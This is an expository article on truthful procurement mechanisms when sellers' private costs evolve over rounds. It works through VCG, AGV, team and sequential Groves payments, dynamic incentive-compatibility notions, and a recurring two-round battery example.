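# Truthful auctions when sellers' private costs change over time

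## Private costs that change from round to round

Dynamic mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for people who deal with one another repeatedly and keep learning things the others cannot observe. Procurement is one of its standard problems. A buyer repeatedly needs energy or some service that several sellers could provide. Each seller's cost depends on a state that only that seller observes, and this state changes between purchases, partly because of what the buyer bought. For example, a battery owner's cost of discharging depends on how much charge is left and what else the owner could do with it, and each unit sold now leaves one less for later.

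A buyer who wants the cheapest supply over the whole run of purchases therefore needs information that only the sellers have. Sellers will report it truthfully if doing so is in their interest, which depends on how the buyer uses the reports to decide purchases and payments. Economists had worked out most of how to get truthful reports for a single purchase by the end of the 1970s, but the main results for repeated purchases with changing private states are much more recent, and their guarantees are weaker in some respects.

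### Mechanisms and the revelation principle

Leonid Hurwicz, whose work began the field of mechanism design in 1960, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written as background to the Nobel prize for this work, explains the definition and the research that followed. In a procurement mechanism, the outcome consists of an allocation, which specifies who supplies what, and a set of payments. A seller's payoff is its payment minus its cost, so a unit of money is worth the same to everybody. Economists call such payoffs quasilinear, and nearly everything below relies on them.

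A seller's *type* is what it knows in a given round that is relevant to its costs and hidden from the auctioneer. In a *reverse auction*, sellers compete to supply a buyer, and those with low costs win. In a *direct mechanism*, sellers report their types, and the reports determine the allocation and the payments. A seller reports truthfully only if the rules make that its best choice.

Theorists can study only direct mechanisms, even though real auctions seldom resemble them, because of the revelation principle: a direct mechanism with honest reports can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. An example shows how the proof works. Suppose two sellers have costs that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the lower bidder wins and is paid its bid. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c bids 5 + c/2, so a seller with cost 4 bids 7. Now suppose that sellers instead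 report their costs, and the auctioneer's software bids 5 + c/2 for a seller who reports c. If a seller with cost 4 reports 3, the software bids 6.5 for it. But the seller could have bid 6.5 in the original auction and preferred 7, so it prefers to report 4.

The Academy notes that a mechanism may have worse equilibria than the intended one, and the principle does not predict which one people will play. The principle also requires a buyer who can commit to the rules. Commitment matters more in a long relationship, because a buyer who learns a seller's cost will be tempted to use it against the seller later. Roger Myerson showed in 1986 that, given commitment, the principle extends to repeated reporting. Bergemann and Välimäki's survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2017) bases its treatment on his result.

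### Two benchmarks from a single round

An allocation is *efficient* if it minimises expected total cost over all remaining rounds. With one round left, this means using the cheapest seller. The best-known way to achieve this is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The buyer chooses the allocation with the lowest total reported cost. It then pays each seller what the other sellers would have cost if that seller were absent, minus what they cost in the chosen allocation. When the buyer wants a single unit, this is the second-price auction: the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid.

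Why honesty is best takes only a line of algebra. A seller's profit is

profit = (others' cost if the seller were absent) − (others' cost under the chosen allocation + the seller's own true cost).

The seller cannot affect the first bracket. The second is total cost, which the auctioneer already minimises if the seller reports its true costs, so a lie can only move the allocation away from the one the seller would choose. This holds whatever the others report, which makes honesty a *dominant strategy*. The seller's net gain is its *marginal contribution*, the amount by which its presence lowers total cost. Yoon (2021) notes in *Dynamic mechanism design* that, in single-round settings, only Groves payments, the family that includes VCG, combine efficiency with dominant-strategy truthfulness.

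The weakness of VCG is that it does not in general achieve *budget balance*, which means that payments among the participants sum to zero. Suppose the buyer also has private information, its value for the unit. If this value is 8 and a lone seller's cost is 5, they should trade. Under VCG, the buyer pays 5, the cost its purchase imposes on the seller, and the seller receives 8, the benefit its supply gives the buyer. Someone outside the auction has to pay the remaining 3.

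Kenneth Arrow and, independently, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way round this in 1979. In their scheme (AGV for short), each participant receives the *expected* benefit that its report brings to the others, averaged over the others' possible types, and the others pay for it. Suppose the same buyer's value is now 8 or 4 and the same seller's cost is 5 or 1, each equally likely. A seller who reports 1 will always trade, which is worth 6 to the buyer on average, so the buyer owes the seller 6. A seller who reports 5 will trade only when the value is 8, which is worth 4 on average, so the buyer owes 4. The buyer also owes the seller's expected cost given the buyer's own report, which is 3 if it reports a value of 8 and 0.5 if it reports 4. With a value of 8 and a cost of 5, the buyer pays 7 and the seller receives 7, so the budget balances.

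Ignoring the part of the payment it cannot influence, the seller whose cost is 5 receives 4 if it reports honestly and expects to bear a cost of 2.5, a gain of 1.5. If it claims a cost of 1, it receives 6 and bears the cost of 5 for certain, a gain of 1. Honesty therefore gives the higher expected gain, but if the seller had known that the buyer's value was 8, honesty would have brought 4 − 5 = −1 and the lie 6 − 5 = 1. AGV is *Bayesian incentive compatible*, meaning that truthful reporting maximises a participant's expected payoff given its beliefs, provided the others are truthful. This incentive can disappear when the uncertainty is removed. Over many rounds, participants see one another's past reports and form sharper beliefs, and Bergemann and Välimäki point out that the simple scheme stops working once participants learn others' types before making their own reports.

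A second drawback of AGV is that some participants would rather stay out. In the example, a buyer with value 4 trades only half the time, so it gets an average value of 2 but pays 5.5 on average. A fixed side payment of 3.5 from the seller would bring this buyer back, but the high-cost seller expects to gain only 3.25 from AGV, so it would lose by making the payment.

### Types that follow a transition law

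Now let the buyer return for another unit. Each seller has a new type in each round, and a *transition law* gives the probabilities of next round's type from this round's type and this round's allocation. Nothing earlier matters once these two are known. This is the Markov property, which Yoon writes as

F(θₜ | all earlier types and allocations) = F(θₜ | θₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where θ is the type and a the allocation. The usual assumption is that everyone knows the law itself. Only the seller sees which type actually comes up.

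Sometimes a seller's private cost changes over time regardless of what the buyer does. Bergemann and Välimäki give the example of a firm whose cost next period is a fraction γ of its cost this period plus a random shock, so high costs tend to persist. If every seller is like this, the cheapest plan is to choose the seller with the lowest cost in each round. A separate second-price auction in each round achieves this, as long as each seller can count on the others to keep bidding truthfully.

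In other cases, the choice of who wins a round changes sellers' later costs. A battery that discharges now has less charge next round. A contractor that wins a job has less spare capacity, or more experience. Pavan, in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, lists procurement from firms whose costs depend on past investments, and workers who become more productive by working. Because today's choice of supplier affects future costs, picking the cheapest seller each round can be a mistake.

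An owner's type can also change because the owner is still learning its true cost or value. That figure may never move, but the owner's type is its belief about the figure, which shifts as evidence comes in. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, study a licence that the seller leases out anew each period, where only the current holder finds out more about what the licence is worth to it. This kind of learning also depends on the allocation, because a bidder has to win the licence to learn more about its value.

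Most of the theory assumes *private values* and *independent types*. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, define private values to mean that other agents' private information does not directly affect an agent's payoff. Your battery's charge may affect how often I win, but not what it costs me to supply. Independent types means that, given past allocations, one seller's type carries no information about another's. Two batteries on the same street in a heatwave would violate this, because if one owner will need its charge for cooling tonight, the other probably will too. The set of sellers also stays fixed. Bergemann and Said (2010), in *Dynamic Auctions*, treat settings where bidders come and go but their information does not change as a separate branch of the subject.

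### A battery and a rival over two rounds

For an ordinary power station, the cost of producing a unit of electricity is mostly fuel. In *The Theory of Storage in a Power System with Stochastic Demand*, Biggar and Hesamzadeh (2025) review the textbook result that generators with constant running costs produce exactly what a cost-minimising planner would order if they take the market price as given and maximise profit. A battery burns no fuel, but discharging it now means the charge can't be used later. The *opportunity cost of stored energy* is what the owner expects to lose later as a result.

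A battery owner's cost of selling power can change considerably over time. *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (2025) derives a battery's ideal bid as the physical cost of discharging plus the marginal value of the charge that would remain. It calculates that value through dynamic programming, which solves for the best plan one period at a time, using historical prices, whereas an owner has to estimate future ones. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), the estimated value of a battery's charge depends on how much charge it holds, the time of day, recent prices, the demand left for it to meet, and whether the region's other batteries are close to empty or close to full. *Minimizing Bid Cost Recovery for Energy Storage with Uniform Pricing* (2026) observes that market operators cannot easily check such an estimate because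 so much of it consists of the owner's expectations and plans.

A small example, used throughout, shows the difficulty. A buyer needs one unit of energy in each of two rounds. Seller A has a battery that holds one unit, cannot be recharged, and can be discharged at no physical cost. With probability q, A will need the unit itself in round 2, when it would be worth 10 to A. In round 1, only A knows q. Seller B can supply one unit per round. Its cost is 7 in round 1 and will be either 1 or 9 in round 2, with equal probability, so 5 on average. There is no discounting.

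This example includes all the ways a type can change. B's cost changes on its own, A's charge depends on the allocation, and A learns in round 2 whether it needs the unit. Values are private, and A's need carries no information about B's cost.

| | A supplies in round 1 | B supplies in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in round 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Expected cost in round 2 if A needs its unit (probability q) | 10 + 5 = 15 | 5 |
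| Expected cost in round 2 if A does not (probability 1 − q) | 5 | 0 |
| Expected total | 5 + 10q | 7 + 5q |

If A sells its unit in round 1, B must supply the buyer in round 2 at an average cost of 5, and A loses 10 if it then needs the unit, which happens with probability q. The expected total cost is 5 + 10q. If A keeps its unit, B supplies the buyer in round 1 at a cost of 7. In round 2, A either needs the unit and uses it, while B supplies the buyer at an average cost of 5, or supplies the buyer itself at no cost. The expected total cost is then 7 + 5q. (When A needs the unit, it should keep it even if B's cost turns out to be 9, since A would lose 10 without it.) A should therefore sell in round 1 when 5 + 10q is less than 7 + 5q, that is, when q is below 0.4.

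So the right decision in round 1 depends on q, which only A knows. A's physical cost is zero for every value of q, so it can't be used to infer q.

### Why a separate auction in each round fails

A natural approach is to run a second-price auction in each of the two rounds. Honesty is a dominant strategy in either round on its own, so the two auctions together might also make a good mechanism.

Suppose A takes "bid your cost" literally and bids 0 in round 1, while B bids 7. A always wins and receives 7. At q = 0.6 this is wasteful, because the expected total cost is 11 and would have been 10 if A had held the unit. It is also bad for A, which receives 7 for a unit whose expected value to A was 8.

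The 8 comes from looking ahead. If A keeps the unit, then with probability q it will use it and gain 10. With probability 1 − q it will have no use for the unit and will offer it in round 2 at a bid of 0. B's honest bid there is 1 or 9, so A wins and collects 5 on average. What A gives up by selling in round 1 is therefore

10q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 5q,

and this is its best bid. The 10q is A's own expected need. The 5(1 − q) is profit it forgoes in the later auction. If B bids 7, A wins exactly when 5 + 5q is below 7, which again means q below 0.4. The auctions then produce the efficient outcome after all. This is no coincidence, because the round-2 auction pays A precisely what its unit saves at that point, so A's private sums agree with the planner's.

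That may look like a vindication of running the auctions separately. It holds only under two conditions, though, and neither is safe.

One assumption is that A forecasts B correctly. The 5 in 5(1 − q) is a belief about what B will bid later, and A can't learn it from its own battery. Suppose A wrongly believes that B's round-2 cost will be 9 with probability 0.9. Then A expects to collect 8.2 in round 2, bids 8.2 + 1.8q, and loses to B's 7 at every q. Even at q = 0, when A will not need the unit itself, the unit stays in the battery and the expected total cost is 7 when it could have been 5. The main attraction of an ordinary second-price auction was that a seller need not think about its rivals. Here A's best bid depends on its view of B's future. With more rounds, it would also depend on how B's later bids respond to what has happened so far.

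The other condition is that B bids its cost of 7, but B has a reason not to. Bergemann and Välimäki describe the problem in the supplement to their 2010 paper, using an ascending auction in which bidders compete each period to use a facility. One bidder has an endless series of jobs, and its rival has a single job of lower value. Efficiency requires that the rival never use the facility. But the first bidder can let the rival win once, after which the rival leaves and the first bidder uses the facility for free. If a payoff next period is worth 0.9 of one today, the first bidder will keep the rival out only if each of its own jobs is worth at least ten times the rival's.

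B can exploit A's battery in the same way. Suppose the buyer will pay at most 10 in any round, and A bids 5 + 5q in round 1. If B loses round 1, A's battery is empty in round 2, so B has no competitor and collects 10 at an average cost of 5, for a profit of 5. If B wins round 1, it receives A's bid of 5 + 5q and spends 7. It then earns a profit in round 2 only if A needs its unit and asks 10 for it, which adds 5q on average. Winning round 1 therefore earns B 10q − 2 over the two rounds, which exceeds 5 only if q is above 0.7. B wins in exactly those cases if it bids 8.5 instead of 7.

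The battery now discharges in round 1 whenever q is below 0.7, although it should do so only below 0.4. At q = 0.6, A bids 8 and B bids 8.5, so the battery discharges and the expected total cost is again 11. Each seller is doing its best given what the other is doing, yet the waste is as large as when A naively bid zero. The buyer's expected bill over the two rounds is 18.5, compared with 16 if B had bid its cost. Although values in the example are private, whether B wants to win depends on A's q, because q determines how much competition B will face in the next round. This dependence comes from the sequence of auctions, not from the sellers' costs.

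Real bidders seem to reason this way. Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Estimation of a Dynamic Auction Game*, studied auctions for highway paving contracts in California between May 1996 and May 1999, where winning a contract ties up a firm's machines for months. In their model, the lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid, and a firm's best bid is the sum of its cost, a margin that depends on current competition, and the future profit it loses if it wins this contract instead of a rival. The last term corresponds to 5(1 − q). Firms with little unfinished work were about twice as likely to bid as firms with a lot, and the estimated cost of taking on another contract rose with the backlog. Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer did not observe costs, so they inferred them from bids by assuming that the firms play an equilibrium. They also had to choose the discount factor, which cannot be estimated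 from the data. They trace the inefficiency of these auctions partly to differences between the firms, which can misallocate contracts under this format even in a single round. The study is therefore better evidence that bids include forgone future profit than of how much waste results.

A direct mechanism would ask A for q and leave the forecasting to the buyer, who knows the transition laws. A could then report how likely it is to want its own electricity without having to guess what B will do in round 2. But if the buyer kept paying second prices in each round, B would still gain by reporting a cost of 8.5 instead of 7, because emptying A's battery in round 1 would still remove a competitor in round 2. The payments therefore have to reflect how each report affects costs in both the current round and the later one.

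## What incentive compatibility means when reports are made every round

When a buyer asks sellers to report their costs every round, a seller can watch what the others do before deciding whether to lie, and can follow one lie with another. Whether honesty is the seller's best strategy also depends on how much it knows when it reports. Economists therefore use several definitions of truthfulness for repeated reporting, some much stronger than others.

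### The seller's problem

Suppose that the buyer publishes all reports and allocations. Bergemann and Välimäki call the record at the start of round t the public history:

hₜ = (r₁, a₁, r₂, a₂, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where r₁ lists every seller's report in round 1 and a₁ is the allocation that followed. The *private history* of seller i adds its own true types, including the current one:

hᵢ,ₜ = (hₜ, θᵢ,₁, …, θᵢ,ₜ).

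Only the seller can compare their true types with their reports and see whether they have lied. A *reporting strategy* specifies a report for every possible private history. The honest strategy is to always report the current type, regardless of past types and reports.

Let Vᵢ be the most that seller i can expect to earn from now on, pᵢ its payment, cᵢ its cost, and δ the value today of one unit of money next round. The seller's problem is then

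Vᵢ(hᵢ,ₜ) = max over reports of E[ pᵢ − cᵢ(aₜ, θᵢ,ₜ) + δ Vᵢ(hᵢ,ₜ₊₁) ].

The expectation is over the other sellers' current types and everyone's later types, which the seller does not know. A report affects this round's payment and allocation. It also becomes part of the history, so it can change later payments, and its effect on the allocation can change the seller's own next type.

In the battery example, suppose for now that B is honest and that the buyer pays A 7 for supplying in round 1, which is B's cost, and whatever B's cost turns out to be for supplying in round 2. Selling in round 1 rather than keeping its unit then lowers the last term of A's formula by 5 + 5q, the same amount as in the separate auctions. At a price of 7, A therefore wants to sell when q is below 0.4. The buyer wants A to sell in the same cases, so A has no reason to misreport q.

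### From the weakest guarantee to the strongest

The main definitions of incentive compatibility differ in what a seller can know and still have no incentive to lie, and in what it must assume about the other sellers.

| Truthful reporting is best | What the seller may know | What it must assume about the others |
|---|---|---|
| from the outset | its own first type | they are honest throughout, and their types follow the known transition laws |
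| on average, after every history (Bayesian) | its private history | the same |
| within-period ex post | its private history and everyone's current types | they are honest now and later, and their later types follow the known laws |
| fully ex post | everyone's types in all rounds, including its own later ones | they are honest throughout |
| as a dominant strategy | all of this, and the others' strategies | nothing |

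Honesty from the outset means that a seller who chooses a complete reporting strategy in round 1 cannot do better than reporting truthfully in every round. Honesty must then also be optimal in every situation that honest sellers have some chance of reaching, because a seller who could gain by lying there would plan to do so from round 1. It need not be optimal in situations that honest sellers never reach.

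Honesty can be an owner's best plan at the outset without being best after every history of reports. Suppose an owner's battery is either charged or empty and cannot be recharged. The buyer asks about it in both rounds and buys the unit for 5 in round 2 if the owner answers "charged" both times. An owner who answers "empty" and then "charged" pays a fine of 100, as does an owner who fails to deliver. With a charged battery, an honest owner earns 5, and every other plan earns at most 0. But if that owner said "empty" in round 1, telling the truth in round 2 would bring the fine of 100, so the owner does better to say "empty" again.

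Bayesian incentive compatibility after every history rules this out. Applying it also requires specifying what sellers believe after events that should not have happened. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach*, assume that a seller still believes the others have been honest, whatever it has observed or done itself.

A seller's beliefs about the others' current types still matter here. Take round 2 of the battery example with A's unit still in the battery, but suppose the unit is worth only 6 to A if A needs it. If A needs the unit, it is now efficient for A to supply when B's cost is 9, but not when B's cost is 1. If A does not need the unit, it should always supply. Suppose the buyer uses the AGV scheme and pays A the average saving its report produces. That is 5 if A reports no need and 4.5 (half of 9) if A reports a need. When A does need the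 unit, its gains are as follows.

| | B's cost is 1 | B's cost is 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports its need | 4.5 | 4.5 − 6 = −1.5 | 1.5 |
| A denies its need | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

Honesty is better for A on average, and also when A has no need, because A then earns 5 by saying so and 4.5 by inventing a need. But if A needs the unit and knows that B's cost is 9, it does better by denying the need, because it will have to supply either way and the denial earns it an extra 0.5.

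Within-period ex post incentive compatibility means that honest reporting remains best for a seller even if it knows everyone's current type. In the original example, paying A 7 in round 1 and B's cost in round 2 achieves this for A. In round 2, A prefers to keep its unit if it needs it and to sell if it doesn't, whether the price is 1 or 9.

A may still regret its report later. If q is 0.3, A reports honestly and sells in round 1 for 7. If it then needs the unit, it ends up 3 worse off than if it had overstated q and kept the unit. If it has no need and B's cost turns out to be 9, it has sold for 7 a unit that would have sold for 9 later. Bergemann and Välimäki call this form of truthfulness "periodic" because it accounts for everything sellers have learned up to the current round, but not for what they learn afterwards.

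Fully ex post truthfulness rules out such regret. Separate second-price auctions have this property when costs change in the same way whoever wins, because each report then matters only in its own round. But they do not make honesty a dominant strategy. Suppose A's cost is 6 in round 1 and 2 in round 2, while B's is 7 in both. If both bid honestly, A earns 1 and then 5. Suppose instead that B plans to bid 0 in round 2 if A wins round 1, and to bid honestly if A loses. A then earns a total of 5 by deliberately losing round 1, but only 1 by bidding honestly in both rounds. In most repeated settings, rivals can react to earlier rounds like this, so dominant-strategy truthfulness is rarely available.

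Dominance is the strongest guarantee only if it must hold for every sequence of types. Some mechanisms make honesty a seller's best choice whatever the other sellers do, but only on average over the seller's own future costs. For example, if the buyer offers A a fixed 7 for its unit in round 1 and nothing afterwards, A can ignore B when deciding whether to sell, but it may still regret selling once it learns its later costs.

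### Checking one lie at a time

A seller choosing in advance which of ten rounds to lie in has 1,023 options, before counting the choice of what to report in each. Checking every plan is impractical, but the *one-shot deviation principle* makes it unnecessary. Zhang and Zhu (2019) state in *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* that if a seller can never gain by lying in a single round, it cannot gain by any finite series of lies.

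This is because any plan with finitely many lies has a last one. The seller is honest from then on, so this is a single lie, and replacing it with the truth does not lower the seller's payoff. The lie before it is now the last and can be replaced in the same way, and so on until every report is honest. If the relationship never ends, the seller could also lie forever, so the argument needs payoffs in the distant future to count for little. Pavan, Segal and Toikka put no upper limit on payments in their model, so they ensure this by assuming that types do not grow too fast relative to the discount factor.

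The principle works only if the check includes lies that follow earlier lies. Suppose the buyer in the charged-or-empty example also pays 6 in compensation to any owner who answers "empty" twice. The owner of a charged battery earns 5 by being honest, pays 100 if it lies only in round 1, earns 0 if it lies only in round 2, and earns 6 if it lies in both. Someone who tested only single departures from an honest record would wrongly conclude that honesty is best, because they would miss that an owner who has already lied in round 1 does better by lying again.

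With Markov types, however, it is usually enough to check sellers that have reported truthfully so far. Pavan, Segal and Toikka point out that a seller's incentives then depend on its current type and its past reports, but not on its past types. Suppose a seller reported a cost of 2 yesterday when its true cost was 5, and its cost today is 3. It has the same possible payments and prospects as a seller that truthfully reported 2 yesterday and also has a cost of 3 today. If reporting truthfully today is best for the seller that was truthful yesterday, it is also best for the one that lied. The argument also requires that a seller's earlier types have no direct effect on its current costs, though past allocations may affect them.

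The comparison also requires that an honest seller could be in the liar's position. In the charged-or-empty example, no honest owner says "empty" in round 1 and has a charged battery in round 2. The types are Markov, but the fine falls only on liars, so making honesty best for honest owners does not ensure that it is best for an owner who has lied. To restore the result, the buyer would also have to make honesty best for an owner who said "empty" in round 1 and has a charged battery in round 2.

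The shortcut can also fail when an earlier type still directly affects later payoffs. Penta (2009), in *Robust Dynamic Mechanism Design*, gives an example in which two people report private signals in each of two rounds, and a planner uses the reports to decide how much of a public good to provide. The good's value to them in round 2 depends on the signals from both rounds. Someone who misreported in round 1 then does best to misreport again in round 2 to cancel the effect of the first lie. Suppose a seller's round-2 cost is the sum of two signals, 5 and 4, and the seller reported the first as 3. If it now truthfully reports 4, the buyer will put its cost at 7, so it reports 6 to bring the total back to 9.

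Penta calls this behaviour self-correcting. A self-correcting seller lies only after an earlier lie, so it never lies if it starts out honest. In the numerical example, the buyer could avoid the problem by asking for the total cost in round 2, because the total would then be the type and the first signal would no longer matter separately. In 1988, Robert Townsend proposed a more general solution, in which participants report their whole history every round and so can admit earlier lies. But a buyer who insists on honesty even from past liars may have to give up some allocation rules. Pavan, Segal and Toikka note that this requirement is restrictive in general when types are not Markov.

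Letting participants quit complicates the check further. In Zhang and Zhu's model, a single participant decides every round both what to report and whether to leave, and each decision affects the other. Someone who intends to leave soon may gain from a lie that would hurt them in the long run, so Zhang and Zhu have to analyse the two decisions together.

### What sellers learn about one another

A *contingent deviation* is a lie that a seller tells only if earlier rounds have revealed certain things about the others. In the earlier case where the unit is worth 6 to A, suppose that B's report in round 1 reveals whether its cost in round 2 will be 1 or 9. The buyer publishes this report but still pays A 5 for reporting no need and 4.5 for reporting a need. If A needs the unit, it earns 1.5 on average by always being honest and −1 by always denying the need. If it denies the need only when B's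 cost will be 9, it earns −1 in that case and 4.5 when B's cost will be 1. The average is 1.75, which is more than A earns by being honest. Such lies are also a main obstacle to balancing the budget over several rounds.

The buyer can prevent the lie by keeping B's report secret. A then has to choose one report for both of B's possible costs, and honesty is again best. In general, if A sees B's report, honesty has to be best for each report A might see, whereas if A doesn't see it, honesty only has to be best on average across those reports. Any auction that meets the first condition also meets the second, so showing sellers less never makes honesty harder to achieve. However, A may still find out about B in some other way, for instance by noticing that B's plant is idle.

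A buyer cannot hide everything from the sellers. A battery owner knows whether it has sold, so if that decision depended on seller B's report, the owner learns something about B. Payments can also reveal information. Pavan, Segal and Toikka first assume that sellers do not see even their own payments, which is harmless in a relationship of finite length because the buyer can pay at the end. They then construct payments that depend only on a seller's own reports and allocations, so the seller can safely see them as they arise.

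Secrecy is unnecessary if the payments make honesty best within each period ex post, because A would then report truthfully even if it knew B's current cost. In their study of efficient mechanisms, Bergemann and Välimäki can therefore let the buyer publish every report and allocation.

The case for confidential reporting comes from Myerson's 1986 extension of the revelation principle to repeated reporting, which shows that it is enough to study mechanisms in which each participant privately reports what it has just learned, hears back only what it is supposed to do, and is honest in equilibrium. When the buyer controls the allocation, a seller need learn nothing beyond its own part of it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, explain a version that Françoise Forges proved, also in 1986. The argument is the same as for a single round. If the centre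 carries out each participant's communication strategy for it, the participant has fewer ways to deviate, so honesty is still best.

Forges's proof of the revelation principle covers Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's plan is a best response from the outset. Economists usually want participants to behave sensibly after unexpected events as well, and Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that the principle can fail under this stricter standard. In their counterexample, one player will punish another only if it believes the other took a particular action. The only possible evidence is the offender's own confession, and the offender will not confess if that brings punishment. The centre can solve this problem if, with a probability close to zero, it promises a player that it will ignore whatever the player reports, but direct mechanisms have no message for making that promise.

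The counterexample depends on participants taking actions that the centre cannot observe. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the principle holds when participants have hidden information but take no hidden actions, and that the stricter standard then allows exactly the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium. This result fits a buyer who cannot see the sellers' costs but controls who supplies, though it may not fit if sellers can secretly run down their batteries between rounds. The proof covers finitely many types and rounds, whereas much of the theory uses a continuous range of types. Their version of the principle also requires honesty only from participants who have been honest so far, so it is compatible with the self-correcting lies in Penta's example.

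### When the buyer does not know what sellers believe

All these guarantees except fully ex post and dominant-strategy truthfulness rely on the sellers roughly agreeing with the buyer about the transition laws. The mistaken forecast that made A bid too high in the separate auctions can also make it misreport in a direct mechanism. Suppose A is sure it won't need its unit and expects to collect 8.2 by waiting, while the buyer pays only 7 in round 1. A will then claim that q is above 0.4 so that the buyer leaves the unit in the battery.

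Penta asked which rules can work without agreement about beliefs. A rule specifies allocations and payments for every possible sequence of types. Participants may have any beliefs about everyone's types in all rounds, including their own future types, and about what the others believe. Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium for all such beliefs if and only if the rule is fully ex post incentive compatible; within-period ex post truthfulness is not enough. Fully ex post incentive compatible means that, for every complete sequence of everyone's types, a participant does at least as well by being honest as by following any other plan, provided the others are honest.

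If honesty is best for every sequence, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a seller assigns to the sequences. If lying is better for even one sequence, a seller who is certain that this sequence will occur will lie. The sequences have to include the seller's own later types because the buyer may be wrong about what the seller expects of its own future, such as A's belief that it will need its unit tomorrow. Penta also showed that once the rule has to work for all beliefs, requiring participants to still find their plans worthwhile in later rounds adds no further restriction.

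This result guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. In the public-good example, each person's value depends partly on the other's signal, with a weight γ. Honesty is an equilibrium for every γ ≥ 0. Penta proved that if γ is below 1, all equilibria lead to honest reports, whatever people believe. With private values γ is zero, so the example has no dishonest equilibria.

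Such robustness is often unattainable. In 2006, Philippe Jehiel and colleagues published an impossibility theorem about ex post incentive compatibility when each person's private information has several dimensions. A participant who learns something new every round always ends up with such information. Penta concludes that the theorem generally leaves little room for robust dynamic mechanisms, although there are economically relevant exceptions.

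## Payments that make truthful reporting efficient

If the buyer knows the transition laws and the sellers share its beliefs about them, the buyer can set payments that make truthful reporting optimal ex post within each period and minimize the cost of supply over the whole run of purchases. The buyer first computes the best plan for every possible set of types. It then sets payments so that whenever a seller's report changes the allocation, the seller's profit changes by the same amount as total surplus.

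### The efficient plan

Let w(a, θₜ) be the total surplus in round t, which is the value of the energy the buyer receives minus the costs of all the sellers. Let W(θₜ) be the largest expected total surplus from round t onwards. Then

W(θₜ) = max over a of { w(a, θₜ) + δ E[ W(θₜ₊₁) | θₜ, a ] }.

The buyer can solve this equation by dynamic programming, starting with the last round, even though W appears on both sides. In the battery example, suppose a unit is worth 10 to the buyer, which is also the most it will pay. If A still has its unit in round 2, the surplus is 10 when A does not need it and 10 minus B's cost when A does, for an average of 10 − 5q. If A has already sold, the surplus is 10 minus B's cost, minus a further 10 if A needs the unit, for an average of 5 − 10q. In round 1, buying from A adds 10 to the surplus and buying from B adds 3. The total is therefore 15 − 10q if A sells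 in round 1 and 13 − 5q if it holds, so A should sell in round 1 when q is below 0.4, as before.

If the relationship has no last round, the buyer can start with any guess for W, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by δ. With δ = 0.9, an error of 100 falls below 1 after 44 passes.

A buyer who wants efficiency arrives at the same plan if it solves the problem again in a later round. Bergemann and Välimäki point out that such a buyer therefore has to commit only to the payments it has promised for the current round. It would need much more commitment if it wanted to maximise its own gain instead.

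### Giving every seller the whole surplus

Athey and Segal's *team mechanism* uses the simplest payments that work. In every round, each seller receives the sum of everyone else's reported payoffs, which here is the buyer's value for the energy minus the other sellers' reported costs. After subtracting its own cost, each seller's payoff equals the total surplus.

In the battery example, A's expected payoff is then 15 − 10q if it sells in round 1 and 13 − 5q if it holds. At q = 0.2, selling gives A 13 and holding gives it 12. At q = 0.6, selling gives 9 and holding gives 10. The efficient choice also gives A its highest expected payoff, so A can't gain by lying.

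The general proof takes four steps. Suppose the others are honest now and later, and let seller i know everyone's current type.

1. The seller's report, together with the others' reports, determines an allocation a.
2. In this round the seller collects the others' payoffs under a and bears its own cost. Since the others reported honestly, this adds up to the true total surplus, w(a, θₜ).
3. If the seller is honest from the next round on, the buyer will then know everyone's true type and follow the efficient plan. The seller's later payoffs are worth W(θₜ₊₁) in expectation.
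4. The seller's payoff from its report is therefore w(a, θₜ) + δ E[W(θₜ₊₁) | θₜ, a]. If the report is true, the buyer chooses the a that makes this expression as large as possible, so no lie can do better.

The one-shot deviation principle extends the result from one lie to any series of lies. The argument also holds after any history, including one in which the seller has lied, because the payments depend only on current reports.

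Step 2 relies on private values. If B's cost depended on A's type, the buyer would use A's report to calculate B's cost, and A could lie to change its payment without changing the allocation. But the proof does not require independent types. If A's need for its charge makes it more likely that a neighbour will need its own, A's report also helps the buyer forecast the neighbour's type. A lie would make that forecast less accurate, and A would bear the full resulting loss in surplus.

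*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012; first presented in 2006) uses the same payments under the name "sequential Groves". In one example, a taxi dispatcher relies on drivers to report where they are. Drivers paid only for their own fares may misstate their location to get more fares. If each driver also receives an amount equal to all the other drivers' earnings, no driver gains by taking a fare that a colleague could serve better. The proof requires everyone to discount the future at the same rate, since otherwise a driver and the dispatcher could rank the same two plans differently.

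These payments are expensive. Each of the n participants ends up with the whole surplus, so someone outside has to contribute n − 1 times that surplus.

### Taking some of the money back

The buyer can recover part of the money without changing anyone's incentives if the amount it takes from each seller doesn't depend on that seller's own reports. In a single round, VCG does this by subtracting what the others would have gained without the seller. Over many rounds, such an amount is harder to find because a seller's report today affects the allocation, which affects the others' types tomorrow.

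Cavallo and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing each participant's charge at the start. Their planner knows everyone's initial type and calculates what the other participants can expect to earn under the efficient plan. It collects that amount from the participant in equal instalments. Each participant expects to keep only what it earns itself, and the payments average out to zero.

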